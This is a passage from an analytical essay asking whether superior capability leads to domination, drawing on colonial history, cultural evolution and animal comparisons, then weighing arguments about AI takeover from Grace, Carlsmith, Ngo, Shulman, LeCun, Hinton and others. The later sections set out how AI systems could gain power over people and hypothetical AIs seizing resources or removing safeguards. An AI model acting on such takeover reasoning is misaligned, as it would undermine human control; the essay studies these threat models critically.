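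Countries further from Europe were less likely to become colonies, and distance over land deterred colonisers far more than distance by sea. A thousand miles of land had about the same effect as 11,000 to 16,000 miles of ocean. That ratio is close to some estimates of how much more it cost to move goods by land than by sea before the railways. This may overstate the protection that land gave, because Russia could reach the Central Asian countries that western Europeans couldn't. The working paper finds broadly similar results without the former Soviet countries. But in the published article, Ertan and colleagues say the effects of distance, disease and latitude depend more on which countries are included than the effect of early development does.

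A later dataset makes even the effect of development less certain. *Land productivity and colonization* (2022) covers 136 countries from 1462 to 1922 and adds a measure of how productive each country's land naturally is. Europeans were more likely to colonise productive land and kept it for longer. Once the analysis includes land productivity, several of the factors from earlier studies no longer have a statistically significant effect. Fertile land gives a society with the technology to conquer another a reason to do it, so a study that leaves out land productivity can easily overestimate the effect of technology.

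### Were Europeans stronger before 1800?

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Hoffman (2015) checked a much-repeated estimate and found that Europeans controlled 84 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica by 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. The Industrial Revolution, which gave Europeans repeating rifles and steam gunboats, can explain much of that. But they already controlled about 35 percent in 1800, when industry had barely begun to spread beyond Britain. Europe itself made up only 8 percent of the land.

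Many historians explain early European expansion by a "military revolution". Kinkel's (2019) review of *Empires of the Weak* summarises the argument that, between 1450 and 1750, guns and new kinds of fortress required European rulers to field larger and better-trained armies, and to build bureaucracies to manage them. On this view, Europeans became good at war by fighting each other and then applied those skills elsewhere.

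Hoffman agrees that military technology was decisive. Like Kokotajlo, he points out that smallpox can't explain European gains in Asia, and he adds that in Africa tropical diseases killed the Europeans. His best evidence comes from seaborne warfare. Albuquerque's men took Malacca from a force nearly twenty times their size, using pikes to turn back war elephants, and quickly built a fortress there. In 1568 the fortress's defenders and their allies held out against a force ten times their size.

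In a review of Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Scheidel (2017) observes that war was common everywhere, so Hoffman also has to explain why it improved European armies and navies so much more than others. Hoffman describes European politics as a tournament in which rulers kept spending heavily on gunpowder weapons to beat each other. According to another review of the book, he argues that Chinese rulers, by contrast, spent less on navies and did not invest steadily in guns because they taxed lightly and worried mostly about nomads.

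In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century and expanded in Asia and Africa largely by deferring to rulers who were too strong to fight. According to the New York Journal of Books' review, he describes Europeans in Africa as keeping to posts on the edge of the continent and buying slaves from local chiefs. Europeans dominated the oceans partly because powerful states that drew their wealth from land had little interest in the sea.

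The dates in the working paper largely support Sharman. Every American country that Ertan and colleagues list was a colony by 1726. In Africa and Asia they list only eleven colonies from before 1842, and two of those, Cape Verde and Mauritius, were uninhabited islands when Europeans found them. Hoffman's own figures also support Sharman. When he recalculated the estimate for 1800, he got between 36 and 51 percent, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled.

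India is the hardest case for Sharman, because Britain began to take it over in the 1750s and 1760s. But most of the soldiers in Britain's Indian armies were Indians, and much of the armies' advantage came from drill, regular pay and supply. Hoffman would count this in his favour, because he defines "gunpowder technology" as "everything that made victory more likely", including training, tactics and administration as well as guns. But a definition this broad has the same problem as any measure of capability that depends on who won. His argument is more convincing where he names the advantage in advance, as with armed ships and fortresses that defenders could supply by sea.

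These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A Portuguese captain could beat larger fleets off the coast of India and still need an Indian ruler's permission to trade a few miles inland. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman considers the West's victory "largely illusory". That claim is too strong for the Americas and much too strong for the world of 1914.

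### Where the advantage failed

The historian Daniel Headrick became known for *The Tools of Empire*, which describes how steamboats, quinine and rifles made the conquests of the nineteenth century possible. He later asked whether the same explanation worked for other periods and found that it often didn't. A reviewer for Connections, a history review site, writes that his second book on the subject seems to undermine the first, but concludes that they complement each other.

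*Imperialism and Technology* (Headrick, 2010) argues that a technology gives people power over particular environments, and that this determines where it helps them in war. Portuguese sailing ships dominated the open Indian Ocean but did badly against galleys in the narrow Red Sea. Horses and steel helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs and Incas, but for centuries Europeans couldn't conquer the grasslands of North and South America. In Africa, disease stopped the Portuguese from repeating what the Spaniards had done in Mexico. By the early nineteenth century the old European advantages had reached their limit, and Britain lost an army in Afghanistan in 1842.

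Industrial technology then shifted the balance toward Europeans. Steamboats could go up shallow rivers that had stopped sailing ships, quinine protected Europeans against malaria, and new rifles let small columns defeat much larger armies. Much of the land Europeans gained after 1800 had belonged to peoples who had kept them out until then.

### Six encounters

The averages hide how differently individual encounters turned out. The population figures below are estimates, and historians still argue about several of them.

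| Case | Gap at the time | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | A few thousand people with spears and clubs against a growing British colony with guns | Within about 30 years of settlement in 1803, most were dead and the British had removed nearly all the rest; descendants survive | Settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people on it; disease; no refuge |
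| Moriori of the Chatham Islands | About 1,700 people who had outlawed killing, against some 900 Māori with guns and recent experience of war | From 1835 the invaders killed more than 200 and enslaved the rest; about 100 were alive in 1862; descendants survive | The Moriori chose not to fight; small islands; no ally |
| Mapuche of southern Chile | Spaniards had steel, guns and horses; the Mapuche soon had horses too | Largely independent from about 1600 until Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883 | No central ruler to capture; quick adaptation; difficult country |
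| Ethiopia at Adwa | Italy was far more industrial, but Ethiopia had modern rifles and perhaps five times as many soldiers | Victory in 1896; Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941 | Imported weapons; numbers; unity; mountains |
| Siam (now Thailand) | Much weaker than Britain or France | Lost territory and some legal powers, but never became a colony | Two rival empires on its borders; concessions; reform |
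| Meiji Japan | No modern industry or steam navy when American warships arrived in 1853 | Accepted unequal treaties, then built an empire of its own | Rapid imitation; an effective state; distance |

The Moriori case is unusual because both sides descended from the same Polynesian settlers and had been separate for only a few centuries. The Māori invaders reached the Chathams on a European ship and destroyed Moriori society with the help of guns, which they had acquired from European traders only within the previous few decades.

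The outcome also depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. British settlers in Tasmania wanted pasture for sheep, and the people living there were in the way. Italy wanted subjects, land and prestige in Ethiopia. Britain and France each wanted to keep the other out of central Siam, and leaving Siam independent achieved this without a war.

### How weaker societies held out

Copying the stronger side's weapons worked best when a society had time and a government able to pay for them. Japan had both, and after 1868 its new government introduced conscription, hired foreign experts and built modern industries. It defeated Russia in 1905. According to Hoffman, Japan and the United States were the only non-European powers that would dare stand up to European forces in 1914. Headrick notes that Egypt tried something similar in the early nineteenth century and failed. Britain occupied it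 in 1882.

Ethiopia shows that a country without modern arms factories could sometimes defeat one that had them. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery that Ethiopia couldn't make, some of them from Italy itself, and used them to beat an Italian army. But Ethiopia still depended on foreign factories. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it had aircraft and poison gas, and Ethiopia had almost nothing to use against either.

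Weaker states could also play their stronger neighbours against each other. Siam gradually gave up its outlying territories to France in the east and Britain in the south, and in 1896 the two powers agreed to leave the centre of the country alone. Menelik got weapons and support from France and Russia, which were glad to see Italy fail. This strategy works only as long as the stronger states would rather deny territory to each other than divide it. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without fighting each other, and no African government took part.

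Difficult terrain and long supply lines protected Afghanistan and helped the Mapuche. The methods that had conquered Mexico and Peru were ineffective in Chile, according to the publisher's description of Headrick's *Power over Peoples*. One reason is that the Mapuche, like the peoples de Soto met, had no emperor to capture. They also learned to fight on horseback and adapted their spears to stop Spanish cavalry. In the years after 1598 they destroyed or emptied the Spanish towns in their territory, and in 1641 Spain recognised a frontier.

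Disease, which had helped Europeans conquer the Americas, protected tropical Africa from them. In the cross-country data, malaria is strongly associated with being colonised later, but not with a significantly lower chance of being colonised at all. This fits Headrick's account, in which Europeans conquered most of Africa within a few decades once they had quinine.

Terrain and disease mostly delayed conquest, and societies used the time very differently. The Meiji government took power in Japan about fifteen years after the American warships arrived, and the country's leaders spent the next thirty years closing much of the technological gap. The Mapuche kept their independence for some 280 years, but by the end of that period Chile had railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles, which overcame most of the Mapuche's old advantages.

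### Conquest, extermination and permanent rule

Most of the peoples whom Europeans conquered survived. Ertan and colleagues cite work on where the ancestors of today's populations lived in 1500, which found that about 80 percent of the world's people live in countries where at least nine-tenths of the population's ancestry is local. Only about 10 percent live in countries such as the United States, where the large majority of ancestors came from another part of the world.

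These figures understate extermination because they are listed by country, and a people that disappeared has no country. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member died in 1829, are now a small part of Canada's history. But the Tasmanians and the Moriori, the two worst cases in the comparison above, did not die out. Writers long described both peoples as extinct, and their living descendants object to this.

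Conquest could also cause enormous loss of life without any plan to exterminate. Hoffman cites demographic research suggesting that the native population of the Americas should have recovered, even after repeated epidemics, if disease had been the only cause of decline. It didn't recover because the conquerors drove people from their homes, forced men to work far away and took women into their own households, so native families had fewer children.

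European rule was usually temporary, at least formally. It lasted an average of about 149 years in the colonised countries, ranging from five years in Ethiopia to 513 in Cape Verde. In most of Africa and Asia, which have 62 of the 92 colonised countries, the people who took over the government at independence were largely descendants of those whom Europeans had conquered. In the Americas and Australia, they were mostly descendants of the settlers. Ertan and colleagues conclude that in such places colonisation "was never really reversed".

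Decolonisation is evidence that superior technology is not enough to keep one people under another's rule. In 1945 the colonial powers had aircraft, tanks and radio, and most of their subjects had none of these. Within thirty years nearly all the large colonies were independent. Headrick concludes that "power over nature may be permanent, but power over people is often ephemeral". He points to insurgents who won on the ground despite losing control of the air.

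Better weapons for the colonised explain only part of this. France had largely beaten the Algerian rebels in the field by 1960, but it left two years later because French voters and politicians no longer thought Algeria was worth fighting to keep. Britain left India without losing a war there. Two world wars had weakened the European powers, nationalist movements had made their colonies hard to govern, and the United States and the Soviet Union both disliked the old empires. Colonial governments also depended on local soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could stop cooperating.

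### What the size of the gap predicts

The technological gap in 1500 predicts how lasting European rule would be better than it predicts whether Europeans would rule. Where people lived by foraging or thinly spread farming, as in Australia and much of North America, settlers regarded the land as open and eventually outnumbered everyone else. Mexico and Peru had dense farming populations, and their people survived under a settler elite and mixed with the newcomers. India and Egypt had much older states and crowded farmland. Europeans ruled them but never settled there in large numbers, and both countries regained their independence.

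The gap is a much weaker predictor of when a country was colonised. When Ertan and colleagues looked only at the colonised countries of Africa and Asia, all three measures of early development together explained 6.8 percent of the variation in when they became colonies. One reason is that the measures stop at 1500, while the gap kept growing. India had most of Europe's technologies in 1500 but was a colony less than three centuries later.

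The technological gap also can't explain why similar neighbours had different fates. Burma and Siam were both long-established Buddhist kingdoms that lived by growing rice, and in 1800 Burma was probably the stronger military power. But Burma shared a frontier with British India and quarrelled with it repeatedly. Britain fought three wars against Burma and annexed what was left of it in 1885. By then France was advancing from the east, and Siam, which stayed independent, lay between the two empires.

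## Was it intelligence that decided these cases?

Nobody has good evidence that colonial conquerors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. The Spaniards and Aztecs, like the British and Burmese, were the same species but differed in weapons, ships, allies, immunity to disease and how their states worked. The archaeological evidence doesn't show that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans, either. So the claim that superior intelligence leads to domination rests almost entirely on what humans have done to other animals. Humans are clearly more intelligent than other animals and dominate many of them, but that doesn't mean intelligence caused the domination.

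### Chimpanzees, mice and moths

If intelligence gives one species power over another, other clever animals should have some of that power too. Carlsmith chose chimpanzees and mice to show that they don't, and AI Impacts chose elephants and moths. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses elephants and gnats, and adds that elephants have no obviously greater control over their environment than gnats do. (Grace is also the main author of the AI Impacts page, so these are not two independent objections.)

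These animals may have nothing to fight over, but lack of motive can't be the whole explanation. An elephant gains nothing by deciding where moths live. Bengio and colleagues limited their warning to parties that compete for the same place, and neither Carlsmith nor Grace offers a pair of rivals to test that warning. Even if the chimpanzees in a forest wanted to get rid of its mice, they would have no idea how.

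The examples refute the rule that the more intelligent of two species controls the other. But there could still be a threshold of intelligence below which a species gains little power over others and above which it gains a great deal. If only humans have crossed it, we can't learn what happens above it by comparing elephants with moths.

The threshold idea fits the evidence, but partly because it is hard to test. Humans are the only living species to have crossed the threshold, and they are unusual in many ways besides intelligence, including their language, hands and long childhood. The idea also makes the comparison with AI less direct, because humans already have whatever chimpanzees lack. AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees only if there were a second threshold, or very large gains still to come beyond the first.

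### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people live almost everywhere on land because they learn from each other well enough for knowledge to build up over generations. They disagree with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who credit "improvisational intelligence", an ability to work out how an unfamiliar environment functions and invent the tools to live in it. Pinker and the others agree that people copy each other, but they think copying mainly saves people the effort of working things out again. Boyd and colleagues think that no individual could have worked out most of this knowledge alone.

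Their best-known evidence comes from stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped British ships into the Arctic with food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. The name of the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

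Lead from the tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's men, so his expedition is imperfect evidence. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, since they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors no longer had kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears that Inuit used for fishing. They remembered these things but couldn't make them. For about forty years they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few fish, although the streams were full of them, and the group shrank. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew.

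Copying alone doesn't make a population more capable. In a simple model, some individuals put effort into learning from the environment, and others avoid that effort by copying. Copying spreads because it is easier, but the environment changes, and as fewer people learn for themselves, more of what they copy is out of date. In the end the population does no better than one in which nobody copies. Boyd and colleagues found that copying helps everyone only if it also improves what the population knows. This can happen if people copy when a problem is hard and experiment when it is easy, if they make small improvements to what they copied, or if they copy the most successful people.

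Knowledge can improve in these ways without anyone understanding much. In 1824 a respected hunter in West Greenland, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied him, made even cruder versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates turned out to work there, keeping a kayak steady enough to fire a gun from. Fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel.

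Experiments with children support the same conclusion. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some useless steps, children copy those steps too. Chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. The chimpanzees' approach is more sensible for a box, but it is a poor way to learn a technique from others when it is too complicated to understand.

This is strong evidence that individual ingenuity was not enough to make humans dominant. The island extinctions are also consistent with this, since later settlers did far more damage than ice-age settlers but had no known advantage in intelligence.

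Intelligence could still have been important. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, start their account of human evolution from an ape that was already highly intelligent. Humans are also much better than other animals at learning closely from others. Carlsmith's definition of intelligence covers such learning, and he says that people's mental abilities give them power collectively, through the culture and technology they inherit. The cultural evidence is consistent with that claim, but not with the claim that humans won because each person could outthink other animals.

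### Was there a threshold?

The cultural account also suggests how a fairly small change in the mind could have produced a very large change in power. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) lists three main differences between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have bigger brains. They have many small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, that make them better at learning from others. And they grow up surrounded by culture. Ngo doubts that the basic workings of the brain changed much, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently. In his account, people came to pass things on more faithfully, and he thinks the growth of culture is very sensitive to how faithfully they do so.

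A population can accumulate more techniques without becoming more inventive if it forgets fewer of them. Suppose it invents ten useful techniques in each generation and forgets 20 percent of those it already has. Its stock stops growing at 50, because by then it forgets ten for every ten it invents. If it forgets only 2 percent, the stock grows to 500.

There may therefore have been no sharp line for humans to cross. In Joseph Noel Walker's interview *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*, Boyd says it is a mistake to think of cumulative culture as either present or absent. He suggests that early hominins may have had "little bubbles of technology" that lasted for a time, then disappeared because learners made too many errors to sustain them.

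### What the cultural account implies for AI

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and from the markets, banks and communications that let him deal with them. If someone with human-level intelligence but no society can do only as much as Alice, then an AI with only human-level intelligence would not be very powerful.

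Grace applies the same reasoning to an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first nuclear weapons, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted scientist of his time. A single AI slightly more intelligent than von Neumann shouldn't be able to do in private what took a hundred thousand people. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but a much weaker one against a takeover by many such systems working together.

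AI systems need not start out like Alice, because they learn from what people have already written. Carlsmith adds that they can form groups and create technology of their own. Human companies outperform individuals at some tasks, but human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them. Neither need be true of a group made up entirely of machines. He also notes that copying artificial systems, and moving information between them, is much easier than doing the same with brains. In the arithmetic above, this would bring the rate of forgetting close to zero. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. If so, AI could be a more serious competitor on the cultural account than on the one that credits individual intelligence.

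Ngo draws the more reassuring conclusion that AI systems can't repeat the enormous gain humans got from acquiring culture, because they have human culture from the beginning. The researcher Carl Shulman replied, in a comment on Ngo's document, that there could be other gains of that kind, such as one from making fewer mistakes in long chains of reasoning. If each of a thousand steps has a 1 percent chance of failing, and one failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance of failure at each step falls to 0.1 percent, the plan succeeds more than a third of the time. Shulman also mentions the possibility of a "super-culture" that wouldn't work with human minds. These ideas are speculative, but they are reasons not to assume that all the large gains are in the past.

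But some of what a society knows is not available to read. Shulman discusses ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced computer chips. One of these machines has more than 100,000 parts, and much of the skill needed to make it belongs to particular engineers and suppliers. He wrote in 2021 that China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own chip industry but had managed to make only less advanced chips. He guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the rest of the world would need between two and ten years to replace them. An AI that had read the whole internet would not have this know-how, though Grace expects that AI systems could pick up some of it if people gave them the same opportunities to learn as human workers.

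The opportunities also matter because other people control them. Bob's power depends on whether they employ him, pay him, listen to him and let him vote. If AI systems have to gain power through society, people can decide how much of this to allow, a choice mammoths and gorillas never had with humans. Grace expects an AI's earnings to usually go to its owners, so the AI could do valuable work for years without gaining power. People could also use whatever an AI invented and sold, much as the Mapuche used Spanish horses, whereas no animal could take up human weapons.

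Grace also separates two ideas. The first is that a party with more control now will tend to gain more. The second is that a more intelligent party will gain control even if its rival starts with more of everything else. People currently hold the money, political offices and armies, so an AI takeover would need something like the second, and Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect it. The spread of humans is some evidence for it, because they began as one uncommon animal among many. But they took tens of thousands of years to become dominant, and during that time their stock of know-how grew while individual people did not get steadily smarter.

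### LeCun on who gives the orders

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on AI, thinks it is a mistake to connect intelligence with domination. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports a social media post he wrote while chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that even among humans, the smartest are not the ones who dominate, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He argued that baboons and wolves have this urge because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans, which are very intelligent but not social, don't have it. He expected AI to resemble a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job.

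LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't decide who rules. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but far less than control. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has little influence on world affairs.

A common reply is that people are too similar for this to tell us much. Ngo argues that because humans are one interbreeding species, the gap between the best human minds and normal ones must be fairly small compared with the gaps between species. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on his document, was not sure. She thought that differences in how individual brains develop could be large, and that among billions of people a few would be far above average.

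Grace rejects the reply too, citing chess. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale. A 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker, so a 2,000-point gap means about 100,000 times as much. For comparison, she cites guesses that amateurs are 400 to 2,800 points better than someone moving pieces at random. People can therefore differ enormously in at least one mental skill. But chess is a narrow skill, and the example doesn't show how much people vary in the abilities that help someone gain power.

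The cultural account gives a better reason to doubt LeCun's comparison. A brilliant employee and an average manager have the same language, tools and laws, and nearly all the same inherited knowledge, so comparing them holds constant most of what made humans powerful. The comparison shows that extra individual intelligence adds little when people share everything else, but it can't show what happens between parties that don't.

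Ruling is also different from being able to win a conflict. A minister gives the orders because officials, police and voters accept the minister's authority, and a smarter adviser has no such support. But as long as the adviser and the minister want the same things, nobody finds out who would win if they didn't. LeCun's example shows that a more intelligent party can be content to serve, but not that a less intelligent party could force it to. Plenty of rulers have lost power to subordinates they trusted.

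LeCun repeated his argument about motives at a conference in India in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would want to dominate only if people built that desire into them.

This may explain why people compete to be president, but it is a poor explanation of what humans have done to other species. Orangutans, LeCun's own example, are losing their forests because people want timber and palm oil, not because people want status over orangutans. The settlers whose rats wiped out flightless birds weren't seeking prestige either. One species can dominate another without wanting to, as long as pursuing what it does want affects the other.

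A more capable agent still has to want something, though. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo concedes that human success came from a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as from intelligence, and that without the drive people would have got nowhere. On this point he is closer to LeCun than to those who think intelligence is enough. He and LeCun disagree about whether AI would acquire goals that bring it into conflict with people, and the history of animals can't settle that.

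### Intelligence and survival

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence has been a success. He accepts that humans are ecologically dominant, but thinks people judge success by the things humans happen to be good at. He prefers to measure success by how long a lineage lasts, which doesn't favour any particular ability.

By this measure humans have achieved very little so far. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have existed for some 450 million years, or 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria, which are microbes that live by photosynthesis, for at least 2.7 billion. Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped animals through mass extinctions either. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, with varied diets, and many of them lived in burrows or in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only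 afterwards. Klotz also cites research finding that living mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they breed slowly. (The ice-age extinctions showed the opposite pattern, so the evidence on brains is mixed.)

His most original argument is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks this was a predictable result of being able to change the world faster than people can foresee the consequences.

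Klotz admits that the comparison suffers from survivorship bias, because we notice the simple lineages that lasted and forget the many that didn't. It also compares a single species, *Homo sapiens*, with horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria, which are large groups made up of many species over time. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with all mammals, which have lasted about 200 million years, or to compare the lifespans of individual species.

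A better comparison still wouldn't show whether intelligence leads to domination, because how long a species lasts is a separate question from whether it controls others. Horseshoe crabs have survived four mass extinctions, but people now catch them for bait and use their blood to test medicines, and the crabs can't stop them. The crabs may well outlive humanity, but humans will still have decided what happened to them in the meantime.

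Klotz thinks even a well-aligned AI system could create dangers it couldn't foresee, as humans have, and he doesn't offer his argument as reassurance about AI.

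## When have more capable parties spared, served or traded with weaker ones?

Mothers look after their babies, farmers guard sheep from wolves, and generals take orders from ministers they could easily arrest. Greater capability doesn't always end badly for the weaker side. But the stronger party has a different reason for holding back in each case, and some of these reasons are much more fragile than others.

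### Mothers and babies

Hinton's only example of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, a late 2025 TMTPost interview, he explains that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that her hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she cares about it. Hinton says evolution put a huge amount of work into this, and he wants developers to do similar work on AI so that it cares more about people than about itself.

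The baby in Hinton's example has little control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and who else may hold it. She dominates it because her decisions settle its fate, and it does well because she wants it to. Hinton openly says that in his picture "we're the babies", and he expects the heads of technology companies to dislike it for that reason. His example is good evidence that a dominant party can be kind, but it gives little support to the idea that a weaker party can stay in charge.

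Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, objects to Hinton's framing. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather aim for collaboration between people and AI. In these short remarks, neither explained what would keep a much stronger AI collaborative, which is the question Hinton is trying to answer.

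A bigger problem for Hinton is that natural selection, not the baby, produced the mother's care. It did so over a very long time, because a baby carries its mother's genes and mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such link to people, so developers would have to produce the care themselves, and Hinton admits he doesn't know how they could.

Maternal care also has limits, although Hinton describes it as unconditional. In the eighteenth century, foundling hospitals in Paris and other European cities took in thousands of infants a year, many of them from mothers who couldn't afford to feed them or feared the shame of an illegitimate birth. Hinton has said that social pressure, as well as instinct, makes mothers care for their babies, but in those cities it often pushed mothers to give them up.

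An AI might rewrite its own code and stop caring about people. He replies that most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts, because they know it would be very bad for the baby. This argument is plausible for an AI that already cares about people, but it doesn't explain how to make an AI care in the first place.

Someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, and he answered "Not really." Balogh (2026) quotes that answer in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and tries to make a start. In a tiny simulated world, a neural network can earn rewards from its own task or bring water to thirsty people. Balogh first proves that if neither the network's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to those people, it learns the same behaviour whatever counts as harm, so someone has to supply any concern for them from outside.

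Balogh restricts a network's choices with a veto. A separate part of the system rates each action by how it affects the other person, and where an acceptable action exists, the network may choose only among acceptable ones. Scaling down the value of harmful actions would not be enough, because a large enough reward would still outweigh the harm. Networks with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the veto worked because the network had no way to remove it. Balogh leaves the hard parts of Hinton's proposal unresolved, with no general result on whether a network would choose to keep the veto and no test of a network more capable than its teacher.

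Guardian readers wrote in with other exceptions to Hinton's rule in January 2025, and biology has some too. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it can make an infected dog aggressive enough to bite, which passes the virus on. Natural selection produced this means of control too, so it required no planning by the virus.

### Domestic animals and partner species

Judged by numbers alone, cattle have done far better by being useful to humans than the aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred them. People keep about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last aurochs died in Poland in 1627.

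Domestication was not so good for the individual animals. Most chickens raised for meat die at about six weeks old, though a chicken can live for years. Domestic animals have also lost more control than most wild ones, because people decide which of them breed and so what later generations will be like. Farmers protect a sheep from wolves and disease because they want its wool and meat, and they usually stop protecting it when it is worth more dead than alive.

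A whole population can also stop being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, most of them working animals, and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they bought tractors, stopped breeding replacements for the horses that died, and planted other crops on the land that had grown the horses' feed.

People keep elderly dogs that do nothing useful, and some pay to protect gorillas they will never see. They do this out of affection or principle, so their care can continue after an animal stops being useful. But this care is very selective, and it has helped dogs much more than chickens.

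Some species cooperate without either one breeding or keeping the other. A small reef fish called the cleaner wrasse swims into the mouths of groupers and eats their parasites. A grouper could swallow the wrasse but usually lets it leave, so the wrasse can clean it again. In parts of Africa, birds called honeyguides lead people to wild bees' nests. The people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. But this partnership has faded in places where people have taken up beekeeping or can buy sugar.

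### Soldiers who obey

An army can usually overpower the government that pays it. In some countries the army has not tried to do so for centuries, even though ministers change and many know little about war. Officers there mostly believe that elected politicians should give the orders. A general who disagreed would need thousands of others to join him, and each would have to worry that the rest would not.

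Elsewhere these restraints have often failed. There have been more than 450 attempted coups since 1950, and about half of them succeeded.

From the ninth century onwards, many Muslim rulers bought soldiers in the hope that they would be more dependable. Dealers supplied boys, often Turks from the steppe, and the ruler's men converted them to Islam, trained them for years and usually then freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks, depended on their master because they had no relatives or allies in the country. They also fought better than almost anyone else he could recruit. Much like an AI developer, a ruler who bought mamluks wanted highly capable servants with no competing loyalties.

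In Egypt, training slave soldiers to be loyal worked until their master died. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of these soldiers, called mamluks, in the 1240s, and died in 1249 while French crusaders were invading. His mamluks defeated the crusaders. A few months later, in 1250, they killed his heir, Turanshah, who had begun promoting his own followers over them. Their training had made them more loyal to al-Salih and each other than to his family. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

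The Ottomans also had slave soldiers, the janissaries, whom they recruited mostly by taking boys from Christian families. Janissaries killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and helped to depose several others, but they always put another member of the dynasty on the throne. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed them with newer troops. Similar systems thus led to a complete takeover in Egypt and a long, violent partnership in Istanbul. Few people could have predicted from the soldiers' training which outcome would follow.

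In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) describes an AI that faces the sultan's problem. The AI wants only to make paperclips and would gain by seizing everyone else's resources. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by creating specialists, so to become powerful enough to seize them, the paperclip AI must create another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would want different things, so it would keep whatever it seized. The paperclip AI foresees this and never creates the specialist.

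This argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI can neither improve itself directly nor reliably control the AIs it makes. An AI that could do either would have no reason to hold back. The history of slave soldiers suggests another difficulty. Rulers knew that mamluks were dangerous but bought them anyway, because they had enemies and needed good soldiers. An AI with rivals might likewise make AIs that it knew could be dangerous to it.

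### Thompson's selfish AI

None of these cases shows what a stronger party would do if it had no affection, principles or fear of its own servants. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that it would still often hold back. Thompson assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson then takes away people's defences one at a time.

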